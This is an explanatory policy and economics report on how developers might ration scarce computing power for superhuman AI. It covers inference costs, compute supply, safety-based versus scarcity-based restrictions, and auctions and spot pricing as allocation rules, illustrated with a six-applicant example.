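# Rationing access to superhuman AI when the computing power to run it is scarce

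## Why the first superhuman AI may be too costly for everyone to use

Rationing access to superhuman AI means deciding who may use the most capable AI systems when there is too little computing power to serve everyone who asks. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at the tasks people give the system. If such a system needs little computing power, its developer can sell it to everyone who wants it, and there is hardly any need for rationing. But when a single answer occupies thousands of chips for several days, the developer must refuse or delay most requests, and some rationing rule then determines whose questions get answered. The rule can be a price, an equal share for each person, a decision by executives, officials or experts, a queue, a lottery, or capacity reserved for particular users.

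How often anyone will need such a rule depends on what the systems cost to run. There is now a fair amount of evidence on that, but it is mixed.

### How a model uses computing power

Training a model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and developers usually quote prices per million tokens. The model writes one token at a time and does a new round of calculation for each, so a long answer costs more than a short one.

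Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a heavy user of an ordinary internet service, such as an office suite, costs the provider little more than a light user, while someone who uses AI ten times more heavily costs roughly ten times more. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute.

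Inference scaling means getting better results from a model by letting it use more compute on each task. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or a developer may have many copies work on one problem and exchange results. OpenAI made the technique prominent in September 2024 with its o1 model, whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more compute per answer. Inference scaling works best on tasks with solutions that people can check, such as proofs and programs, and on tasks that take people a long time. A developer can also use 1,000 times more compute on a hard problem than on an easy one.

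### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) works out what this could mean for access. He starts with the older way of improving AI, which was to train bigger models. Training takes a vast number of chips, and when it ends the developer can use the same chips for inference. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies of the model. A model made this way can reach the whole market almost at once.

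Suppose that the improvement comes from spending 100 times more compute on each task. A developer with the same amount of compute each day could then complete only 1% as many tasks. Ord adds that one could equally picture the same number of copies working at a hundredth of the speed, which gives the same daily output.

Each tenfold increase in inference compute can multiply the cost of a task by up to ten, so the first systems to match human workers may cost more than the workers do. Under the older pattern, AI labour might have been far cheaper than human labour from the start, and developers could have spent the profits on more chips and more copies. High running costs would limit this reinvestment. Ord sees some benefit in this, since policymakers and safety researchers could examine such a system before it changed society. A drawback is that users with more money get more capable AI.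 Ord points out that by October 2025 OpenAI was already charging ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

Ord raises two ways the argument could fail. First, gains from inference scaling often level off after compute per task has grown by a few factors of ten, and further spending then doesn't help until researchers find a better method. Second, developers can put the extra compute into training. They let a model think at length, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, a step known as distillation. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play by repeating this cycle. If it works as well for language models, the developer pays the high cost once and each later user pays little. In 2025 Ord had not seen any laboratory succeed at this with language models.

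In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR to estimate whether AI already costs as much as people. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Dividing the cost of such a task by its length gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120. At their best-value task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. Their rates rose steeply near the limit of their ability. GPT-5's rate rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 reached $350.

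These dollar figures are weak evidence. Ord notes that METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and the true prices may be several times lower. The method probably also overstates hourly rates, because it divides the budget needed for a model to reach its limit by the length of one task, when that budget also pays for successes on much longer tasks. The models are also old by now. The shape of the curves is more convincing than their height. Every agent on the chart improved less with each extra dollar as it neared the hardest work it could do.

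### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world can produce and compares that with the number people want. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, imagined the 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips in circulation at the end of 2025 all running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The researchers calculated how long the chips would need to read a request and write the reply. They then adjusted these calculations using 111 experiments on real hardware, which lowered the expected output of a typical rack by more than a third.

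The result depends heavily on how much text comes with each request. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000. AI agents carry a long record of their work from step to step, so their speeds belong towards the low end of that range. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI took the token use of engineers at Apple and staff at Meta, extended it to every software developer who uses AI daily, and got between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It based its growth estimate on the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, which was rising about tenfold a year. If demand and supply kept growing at their current rates, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year, and even a tenfold surplus of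 capacity would disappear in a little over two years.

The tenfold growth in processed tokens needs careful reading, though, because chips must have had the capacity to process them all. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a model of fixed size grew 3.4 times, then idle chips or smaller, more efficient models must have covered the difference. Epoch AI allows for this and describes its estimates as highly uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models they run are. It therefore forecasts a split market, in which prices for the largest models rise and everyday users move to small models that soon match earlier frontier models.

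Newer data shows no sign that supply is catching up. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from roughly six in 2023. If that pace continues, growth in the total stock will also fall towards 2.5, below the 3.4 in the May estimate. Manufacturers cannot respond quickly. Heim describes chip plants that need near-full order books to survive, turbine makers that had seen a decade of flat sales, and a shortage of factory space for memory.

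### The objection from falling costs

The main objection to Ord is that a new capability is expensive at first but does not stay expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. A task that costs $1,000 today would then cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after. The reply also cautions that very small models may never manage general agentic work, and that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on the benchmarks researchers use to measure the fall in cost.

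In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, accepts that a given level of AI ability is getting cheaper, but argues that the price of the most capable models matters more. Leicht's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, chiefly for security reasons. Efficiency gains may make Mythos-level ability very cheap within a year, but "they don't mean that Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos". Frontier capability has become more expensive over time, and price data in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) support this. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls fast, but much of the advance in top scores has required more expensive models.

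So the price of old capability falls while the price of the newest rises, and the dispute is over who needs the newest. Leicht argues that anyone with a rival does. A company defending its network against attackers who have this year's model gains little from buying last year's at a tenth of the price, and neither does a firm racing a competitor to a patent. This argument is much weaker for people whose needs don't depend on what others have. If a year-old model can diagnose a patient's rare disease, the existence of a better model doesn't make that diagnosis less useful.

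### From $200 to several million dollars

The cost of superhuman work is clearest in mathematics, because the problems are famous and computers can check the proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An unreleased model found them, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result, at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog note of the same title, read the figure as up to $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI's wording gives it as the total.

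Either way, the figure covers only the solutions that worked. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but had spent little on each and could have pushed much further. Nobody has published what the failed attempts cost. Still, at anything like these prices, a university department could easily afford such work, and there would be little need to ration it.

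Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a result at the other end of the scale. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI took it up after hearing rumours of results elsewhere, and had its answer 88 hours after launching the first of about 10,000 agents that worked at once. The work used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

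An outside estimate is consistent with this. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes, more than 30,000 times the cost of an average August result. OpenAI's internal model was more capable than Astra and its true running cost is unknown, so these figures indicate only the rough scale. Willison also mentions a project between these extremes, in which Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

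An applicant could not have predicted from the problems themselves how much computing each would take. During the September effort, OpenAI's agents also settled a question closely related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes itself. The company had first spread its agents over all the open Millennium Prize problems, and it moved them to Navier–Stokes only when the easier result made success there look likely.

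### When scarcity would be severe, mild or brief

A run is one large, costly piece of work by such a system on a single question. According to a later estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could keep 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents working at once. That would be enough for 3,300 to 17,100 simultaneous runs of the Navier–Stokes kind, at 10,000 agents each, if nobody used AI for anything else.

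A single developer has far less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million). That is about 13% of what Nvidia alone had sold by then. Heim cites reports that about 60% of developers' compute goes to research and development. If those proportions hold, one leading company could host perhaps 180 to 900 such runs at a time, but only if it turned away all its ordinary customers.

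Scarcity would be severe if the questions people care about most are like Navier–Stokes, where results keep improving as compute per task rises, with no plateau in reach, and if the applicants are rivals who each need the newest system. A few hundred places would not be enough for the world's drug companies, armed forces, banks and universities. The scarcity would be even worse if only one developer had a good enough system, because applicants could not go elsewhere.

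A shortage would be mild if most valuable questions resemble the ten August problems. Competition between developers would also help. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved five of the ten within a day using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so those five did not require OpenAI's unreleased model. Under these conditions, a shortage would affect only a few exceptional runs, and everyone else would notice little beyond higher prices or usage limits at busy times.

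How long the shortage would last depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall by a factor of five to ten each year, a $6.5 million run would cost $2,000 in three and a half to five years, or sooner if distillation works well. That is a short wait for a question in pure mathematics, but far too long in an epidemic or for a company whose competitor got its answer in the first month. The shortage can also return with each new generation of models, because the next one that can solve a new class of problems may also be expensive at first.

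## What is being rationed, and how to judge a rationing rule

A rationing rule is any procedure that determines whom a developer serves when it cannot serve everyone. This includes price, because a high price also turns people away and because price is the rule most developers already use. The definition is broader than the everyday sense of rationing, which is usually what governments do in wartime instead of letting prices rise. It also covers unplanned arrangements. If a company sets no rule and its servers fill up, the customers who connect first get served, which amounts to a queue.

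A full description of a rationing rule covers who may apply, what unit they apply for, what determines their order, and whether a winner may sell its place. The allocator is the person or body that writes or applies the rule. Sometimes there are two allocators, as when a government decides who is eligible and a company decides who goes first.

### Scarcity and safety

A developer may also turn people away because it fears what they would do with the system, and the applicant gets the same refusal as when computing power is short. If the developer would let more people in once it had many more chips, scarcity was keeping them out, but if it would still refuse the same people, the restriction is for safety.

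In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, a clear example of a safety restriction. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. It had the chips to run them, and more chips would not have restored anyone's access.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company kept it from general sale largely for that reason. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this restriction, according to a footnote. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the announcement of the limited release, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations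 that maintain critical software.

Anthropic then proposed to admit about 70 more companies, and the White House objected. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials had security concerns and worried that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the AI adviser David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. But an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

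Neither side's claim is conclusive, because officials who want a model for themselves have a reason to doubt that there is enough compute for everyone, and a company looking for customers has a reason to deny a shortage. Leicht wrote around that time that Anthropic was so short of compute that it was seeking spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

The best evidence came in June, when Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards that send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, with some of those safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The same model should need about the same computing power under either name, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why Mythos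 5 stayed closed to customers who could buy Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the next version, Mythos 5.1, still went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

Fable 5 itself faced the other kind of restriction. Anthropic included it in subscription plans for two weeks, after which subscribers would have to buy credits until the company had "sufficient capacity" to put it back. Anthropic restored the model to its more expensive plans from 20 July, at 50% of their usage limits (Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). Willison attributed the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up the chips. This scarcity is partly the developer's choice, since a company that uses most of its compute for research has less left for customers.

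The June release does not prove why Anthropic restricted access in April, because Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as its successor and may have needed more compute. Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, held them back until stronger safeguards were ready in June, and probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as part of Amodei's defence of the company's record, so it is not neutral evidence, but it is consistent with safety being the main reason for the original restriction. Compute may well have mattered more to the later decision about how many partners to add.

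Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* grants that the cautious release may have been justified, but argues that the company's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for its business. That is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of refusal. A firm short of chips may prefer to cite safety, and a government that wants priority may prefer to cite security. Leicht expects the motives to become more mixed over time, because a government that controls access for security reasons can later use that control to win trade disputes or favour its own companies.

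A rule for rationing scarce computing power should be judged by how well it chooses among people who could all be served safely, while a safety restriction should be judged by the harm it prevents. From here on, this report assumes that every applicant has passed whatever safety check applies.

### Tokens, seats, speed, runs and answers

Tokens are the easiest thing to ration, because developers already count them and they can be divided into shares of any size. But a share may be too small to finish a task. If the output tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were divided equally among 10,000 people, each would get 13 million, worth $650 at Fable 5's price. That is plenty for everyday programming, but nobody could have attempted the proof with it.

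Some developers give out credits in dollars, so the amount of compute a credit buys depends on the price. Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens, enough for about six runs the size of the Navier–Stokes effort. At Mythos 5's lower price, it would buy 2 trillion, enough for about fifteen.

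A seat is the right of one person or organisation to use the system, normally for a fixed fee. Glasswing partners had something like seats, though they also paid for tokens. Seats make it easy to control who gets in, but holders can use very different amounts. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 Claude subscription could yield $8,000 worth of tokens at public prices. Most subscribers presumably use far less. A developer that sells seats therefore also needs usage limits. The 50% in Anthropic's July arrangement refers to limits of this kind.

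Developers can ration speed too, by slowing everyone's work down instead of turning some applicants away. Slow service rarely looks like a refusal, and it hardly matters to some users, such as a mathematician who can wait a month for a proof. But a hospital whose network is under attack may get no benefit from an answer that arrives a week later. Developers can also lower quality, by sending requests to a weaker model at busy times.

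Whole runs are the natural unit for superhuman work on hard questions. Unlike ordinary use, a search for a proof or a drug may produce nothing of value if it is only half completed. The shared example below therefore uses runs. Equal division, which is simple with tokens, is difficult with whole runs.

Finally, the answers need a rule of their own, because the people who may read a run's result need not be the same as the people who may start the run. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but committed to sharing what it learned with the rest of the industry, and when a partner used the model to repair a browser, everyone who installed the next update was safer. An allocator can grant runs only to applicants who agree to publish the results.

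### Why an answer is different from bread

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. The compute used in a run is rival, since chips working for a bank cannot work for a hospital at the same time. The answer that the run produces isn't rival, so once a research institute has published the design of a malaria vaccine, a thousand factories can use it at once.

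Someone rationing bread can often reasonably consider only how hungry each applicant is, but someone rationing AI runs also has to consider what each applicant will do with the answer. Two applicants may want the same compute equally, while one will publish a result that helps millions of people and the other will keep its result secret.

Some answers lose their value to the owner when others learn them. Suppose a hedge fund learns from a run that a company's shares will soon rise from $50 to $55. It quietly buys 10 million shares and makes $50 million. Had it published the forecast first, other investors would have pushed the price to $55 at once, leaving the fund with nothing to gain.

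Most applications lie between the vaccine and the share tip. A drug company that patents a compound has to publish it, but can stop others from making it for about twenty years. A defence ministry needs secrecy for as long as a rival could use what it knows. Publication does not always help everyone. Knowledge of a flaw in widely used software is dangerous until somebody has repaired it, so it is better to tell the maintainers first and the public afterwards.

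What an applicant would pay for an answer is a poor guide to what the answer is worth to everyone. Two classic economics papers explain why, one showing how the payment can understate that worth and the other how it can overstate it.

Arrow (1962) argues in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a market economy will invest too little in invention. Information is costly to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on, so once it exists, the best price for it is zero. Any higher price excludes people who could have used it at almost no extra cost. But at a price of zero, nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it and no longer need to pay once they have. Patents help only partly, because others can learn from an invention and work around it. Research is also risky, and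 investors cannot fully insure against failure. Basic research is especially unlikely to earn its full value, because its results mainly feed into other research.

Suppose a run costs $30 million in chips and power and leads to a discovery worth $100 million in total to the people who use it, but the discoverer can collect only $20 million in licence fees. The discoverer won't pay for the run, although it would make everyone together $70 million better off.

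*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that the error can also go in the opposite direction. It distinguishes discovery, which is learning something that would stay hidden unless somebody worked it out, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will find out anyway. In its simplest model, people own fixed amounts of goods and can only trade them. One person who knows the future can profit by trading with those who don't, but the total quantity of goods stays the same, so every gain is another person's loss and the community as a whole should pay nothing to learn the future early.

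The hedge fund is in this position because its $50 million comes from people who sold shares at $50 and would otherwise have held shares worth $55. If the run used the same $30 million worth of chips and power, the fund would gain $20 million, but everyone together, including the fund, would lose $30 million. A developer that looked only at the two offers would sell to the fund and lose the discoverer as a customer.

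Hirshleifer's result depends on the assumption that people can use the knowledge only to trade. If farmers learn early that a drought is coming, they can plant a different crop, and their foreknowledge then has social value. Share prices that become accurate a week sooner may likewise direct some investment to better uses, so the social value of the fund's forecast is probably small rather than zero. Arrow's conclusion also has exceptions. For example, Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor can bet on the consequences of an invention before announcing it. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, could in principle have profited by buying land suited to cotton, whether or not anyone respected his patent. A drug company with a superhuman system could similarly bet against its competitors' shares.

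Wealth distorts bids further. An applicant's willingness to pay, the most it would give for a run, cannot exceed what it can afford. A poor institute may therefore bid little both because it cannot charge for what it publishes and because it had little money to begin with. A loan could help with the second problem but not the first, because there would be no income to repay it with.

### Six tests for a rule

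The simplest test of a rationing rule is total benefit, which adds up the social benefit of every run the rule grants. A run's social benefit is the good it does for everyone affected, including people who didn't request it. The total doesn't depend on who benefits, so a rule that serves ten rich patients scores as well as one that serves ten poor patients if the treatment helps each of them equally.

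Equal treatment of equal claims means that two applicants with equally strong claims have the same chance of being served. A rule fails this test if two laboratories submit equally good proposals and one gets a run because its director knows the developer's chief executive, even though the total benefit would have been the same had the other laboratory been chosen. People disagree about what makes claims equal. Some would count only the merit of the question, while others would count past contributions or the number of people who support the request.

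Under priority to need, the first runs go to those who would be worst off without one. This rule often favors the same runs as maximizing total benefit, but not always. A run that slightly relieves a few people with a terrible disease may do less good in total than one that saves a million commuters ten minutes a day. Need also depends on the alternatives, so an applicant who could get nearly the same answer from last year's model or a competing developer needs the run less.

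A rule resists gaming if applicants cannot improve their chances by misrepresenting themselves. They might exaggerate the benefit of their project, register five shell companies to get five shares, or request a seat they intend to resell. A rule fails this test if an honest applicant would do worse than a dishonest one with the same project. Good behaviour in the first month is weak evidence that a rule resists gaming, because people need time to learn how to exploit it.

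A rationing rule can also waste resources, including the weeks scientists spend on failed applications, the time lobbyists spend competing for places, and the hours chips stand idle while a committee deliberates. A payment to the developer does not count as waste. If a bank pays $40 million for a run, the developer can spend that money on more chips, whereas $1 million spent on lobbying for a place uses up working time that nobody gets back.

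The last test is how much discretion the published rule leaves the allocator, and whether outsiders can check the allocator's choices. Some discretion is useful because the people writing a rule can't foresee every emergency, but it also gives the allocator power over applicants. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, made a related point to Axios about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Tillipman said that when the government regulates through contracts, the agency negotiating the contract gains a huge amount of power and in effect sets policy for the whole administration.

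Hidden discretion is the hardest kind to control, because customers who don't know they have received worse service cannot complain about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing frontier models. Stratechery quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its statement that users would not see it. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, and now tells users when it passes such a request to a weaker model. The company gave safety as its reason for the original plan, but an allocator short of compute could secretly slow down disfavoured customers in the same way.

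### The shared example

The sections on individual rules all use the same case. A developer can carry out two runs this month, and six applicants each want one. Every run takes the same amount of compute, none can be divided, and no other developer can do the work.

| Applicant | What it wants | Social benefit (score) | Maximum bid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund | A forecast of share prices, kept secret | 1 | 50 |
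| Drug company | A new compound, to be patented | 8 | 30 |
| Malaria institute | A vaccine design, to be published | 10 | 0.5 |
| Defence ministry | Weak points in its own and a rival's networks | 4 | 40 |
| Budget watchdog | A public check of the government's spending plans | 6 | 0.2 |
| Mathematician | A proof of an open conjecture | 3 | 0.01 |

The applicants can form fifteen pairs. The best pair, the malaria institute and the drug company, yields 10 + 8 = 18 points of benefit, while the worst, the hedge fund and the mathematician, yields 4. All six runs would yield 32, so even the best pair falls 14 points short, and only more compute could make up the difference.

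The table illustrates both Arrow's and Hirshleifer's arguments. The hedge fund bids 100 times as much as the malaria institute for a run with a tenth of the benefit. The watchdog's report would be useful to every taxpayer, but none of them has to pay for it, so the watchdog can bid only what its small budget allows. The drug company is the only applicant with both a high score and a high bid, because a patent lets it charge for much of the benefit it creates.

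The benefit scores are invented, and in practice nobody knows the real ones. A run may fail, as some of OpenAI's attempts on major open problems did, so the drug company's 8 could stand for a 50% chance of something worth 16. The benefits of a proof may arrive decades later, or never. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the scores. For example, the defence ministry's 4 might be higher if only its own citizens counted, and below zero if people in the rival country counted equally.

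Such disputes can change who should win. If the ministry persuaded the allocator that its run deserved a 9, the best pair would become the malaria institute and the ministry, with a total of 19, and the drug company would lose its place.

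## Price: serving those who bid most

The developer can use a price to allocate the two runs without anyone having to agree on benefit scores. It raises the price until only two applicants still want to buy. At $100,000 a run, five of the six applicants in the shared example would take one, and at $1 million three would. Once the price passes $30 million, only the hedge fund and the defence ministry remain. The other four have dropped out because a run costs more than they can or will pay, though the developer has not formally refused them.

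A high price gives applicants who could manage with last year's model a reason to use it, and those who can wait a reason to come back when the price is lower. The developer does not need a committee to choose among applicants, and it can spend the money on more chips. *The Price System and Distributive Justice*, a defence of markets published by Libertarianism.org, concedes that allocation by willingness to pay is imperfect but argues that it has important advantages over the alternatives. However, a high price also drives away applicants with little money, and the developer cannot tell them apart from those with little use for a run.

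In practice the developer doesn't know the bids in advance. If it posts a price of $20 million, three applicants accept and it must turn one away by some other rule. If it posts $45 million, one run goes unsold. An auction avoids both problems by letting the applicants' bids set the price.

### Why honest bidding can pay

Suppose first that each winner pays what it bid. The hedge fund would pay up to $50 million but would gain nothing at that price, so it tries to guess the highest losing bid and offer slightly more. If it guesses $25 million and the drug company bids $30 million, the fund misses a run it would gladly have bought for $31 million.

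The standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. The auctioneer gives the runs to the highest bidders and charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. Without the hedge fund, the ministry would win a run worth $40 million to it, and the drug company would win one worth $30 million. With the fund present, the drug company loses its run, so the fund pays $30 million. The ministry also displaces the drug company, so it pays $30 million too. Both winners therefore pay the highest losing bid. The winners' runs produce a total benefit of 5, while the best pair would produce 18.

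The fund's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bid $60 million, it would still pay $30 million. The higher bid would matter only if rivals pushed the charge above $50 million, and then the fund would win at a loss. If it bid $25 million, it would miss out on a $20 million gain. The drug company could win by bidding $45 million, but it would pay $40 million for a run worth $30 million to it. Each applicant does best by bidding exactly what a run is worth to it, whatever the others do.

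That argument assumes the bidders act separately. If the hedge fund secretly paid the drug company $5 million to stay away, the highest losing bid would fall to the malaria institute's $0.5 million. The fund would save $24.5 million after the bribe, and the drug company would have $5 million instead of nothing.

"Loss" is also defined narrowly in this auction, as only what other bidders lose, measured by their own bids. People who would have avoided malaria don't bid, so no winner pays for their loss.

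### An auction for queued requests

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models. The auction is designed for ordinary requests waiting at a busy server. Everyone in the batch eventually gets an answer, and bids determine the order.

Serving requests strictly in order of bid would waste scarce computing power, because requests often share text. Before a model answers a request, it reads the text and stores intermediate results in a memory called a cache. If two requests begin with the same long contract, the model can reuse the results from the first and read only the new part of the second. But the cache is small, so if the server handles an unrelated request with a higher bid in between, it may have to delete the stored results and process the contract again.

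Harris and colleagues therefore make the server finish all the requests that share an opening before it moves on. Large groups can contain smaller ones, such as several questions about one clause of the contract. The bids decide only the order of the groups and the order within each group, and the server takes the group with the highest average bid first. The researchers prove that no other order that keeps the groups together gives users more total value, and that this total is at least half of what the server could achieve if it could split the groups.

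In a batch of four requests, each bid states what a user would pay to move from last place to first. Three requests about one contract carry bids of 9, 2 and 1 cents, and an unrelated request carries a bid of 5 cents. The contract group averages 4 cents, so the unrelated request goes first despite the 9-cent bid. This pushes the other three back one place each, a third of the way from front to back. Their combined loss is a third of 12 cents, so the user at the front pays 4 cents for a position worth 5.

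The researchers tested the auction on one Nvidia H100 chip with 1,024 requests waiting, and compared it with a server that kept the same groups together but ignored the bids. When users' valuations were independent, the auction raised their total value by 12 to 18.6%, with almost no change in waiting times or in how often the model could reuse stored text. When valuations were not independent, the gain reached 100% in the most favourable test, where only one group had positive bids and the server could put it first without breaking up any group. The auction achieved about 80% of the total value produced by serving requests strictly in order of bid, but strict order made the average wait up to twelve times longer.

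These tests support the scheduling method more than the claim about honesty. Harris and colleagues generated the valuations by computer and assumed that every user bid truthfully. They also point out that a user with a fixed budget has a reason not to, because honest bidding, though best in any single auction, may use up a month's money before the most important request comes along. They designed a bidding program that lowers all of a user's bids when spending runs ahead of plan. When several users ran such programs, total value fell by about 10% on average. The researchers leave collusion to later work.

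Shared text would probably matter less for whole superhuman runs, because thousands of agents working on one question mostly share text with each other and the developer can treat the run as one group. Budgets would matter more, because someone who sends a thousand requests can spread a budget over them, but a single run could use up all of a small institute's money.

### Prices that change with the hour

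A provider can also let prices follow demand without an auction, by quoting a new price every few minutes. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, works out what that price should be. Providers buy enough chips for their busiest hour, so many chips sit idle at other times. They sell some of this spare capacity at a discount, typically half price, to customers who can wait up to a day. The discount is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

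Zhu proposes a spot price for work that the provider may interrupt but must finish by a deadline. The most profitable spot price is halfway between the price of immediate service and the cost of the capacity, including any other sales the provider gives up. Suppose immediate service costs $10 per million tokens. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the cost is close to zero and the spot price should be about $5, or half off, as with today's discount. If demand from other customers is high enough that spot work costs the provider $6 in lost sales, the spot price should be $8.

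Zhu tested the method in a simulated week with 512 chips, a surge of demand after a model launch and a temporary cut in electricity. It raised profit by a modest 7.4% compared with a fixed half-price discount. It also left spot buyers better off, partly because the provider completed more of their work. The test involved no real customers, and Zhu assumes the provider has a monopoly over its own spare capacity. Close rivals would push the spot price below the halfway point, towards cost.

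Spot prices favour people who can wait, as the mathematician in the shared example can. But even at half of Willison's $6.5 million estimate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost 325 times the mathematician's $10,000.

A bidder who cannot see the other bids has to trust the seller about what the highest losing bid was. For example, Amazon began selling spare cloud computing capacity at spot prices in 2009, but Zhu cites research which found that an open market did not always set the early prices. Amazon later replaced bidding with smoothed prices that it set itself.

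### Zuckerberg's auction for superintelligence

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed an auction for the most capable AI. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more compute. Zuckerberg writes that the auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". The essay accepts that compute will always be finite, however intelligent AI becomes. It does not give the auction's rules, so one can test only the premises that any such auction would need.

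The safest premise is that bids reveal value, and with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges they largely do, apart from the problems with budgets and collusion. But bidders must also know what an answer is worth before they have it. A drug company that buys a hundred runs a year can learn what they bring in on average, while a family that wants one run on a child's rare illness has no such record. The premise therefore holds best for small purchases that people make often.

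Inferring what people collectively find valuable from what each bidder would pay is a much bigger step. Daly, a software consultant, objects in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical reading of the essay, that auctions allocate resources "to whoever pays the clearing price". This objection is correct in the shared example, where the auction works perfectly and everyone bids honestly, yet the two runs yield only 5 points of benefit.

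Now suppose that all six applicants were equally rich and each bid its benefit score in millions of dollars. The malaria institute would bid $10 million, the drug company $8 million and the budget watchdog $6 million. The institute and the drug company would win and pay $6 million each. Their combined benefit would be 18, the best possible total. The auction's rules are the same in both cases, so the 13-point difference in benefit comes entirely from the gap between bids and benefits.

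Equal wealth alone would not close that gap. The hedge fund could still bid $50 million by borrowing against its expected trading profits, and the watchdog still couldn't charge taxpayers for its report. For an auction to do what Zuckerberg says, wealth must be fairly equal and most of an answer's benefit must go to the person who buys it. Many personal uses meet the second condition. Someone who pays for help with a tax return, for example, gets nearly all the benefit.

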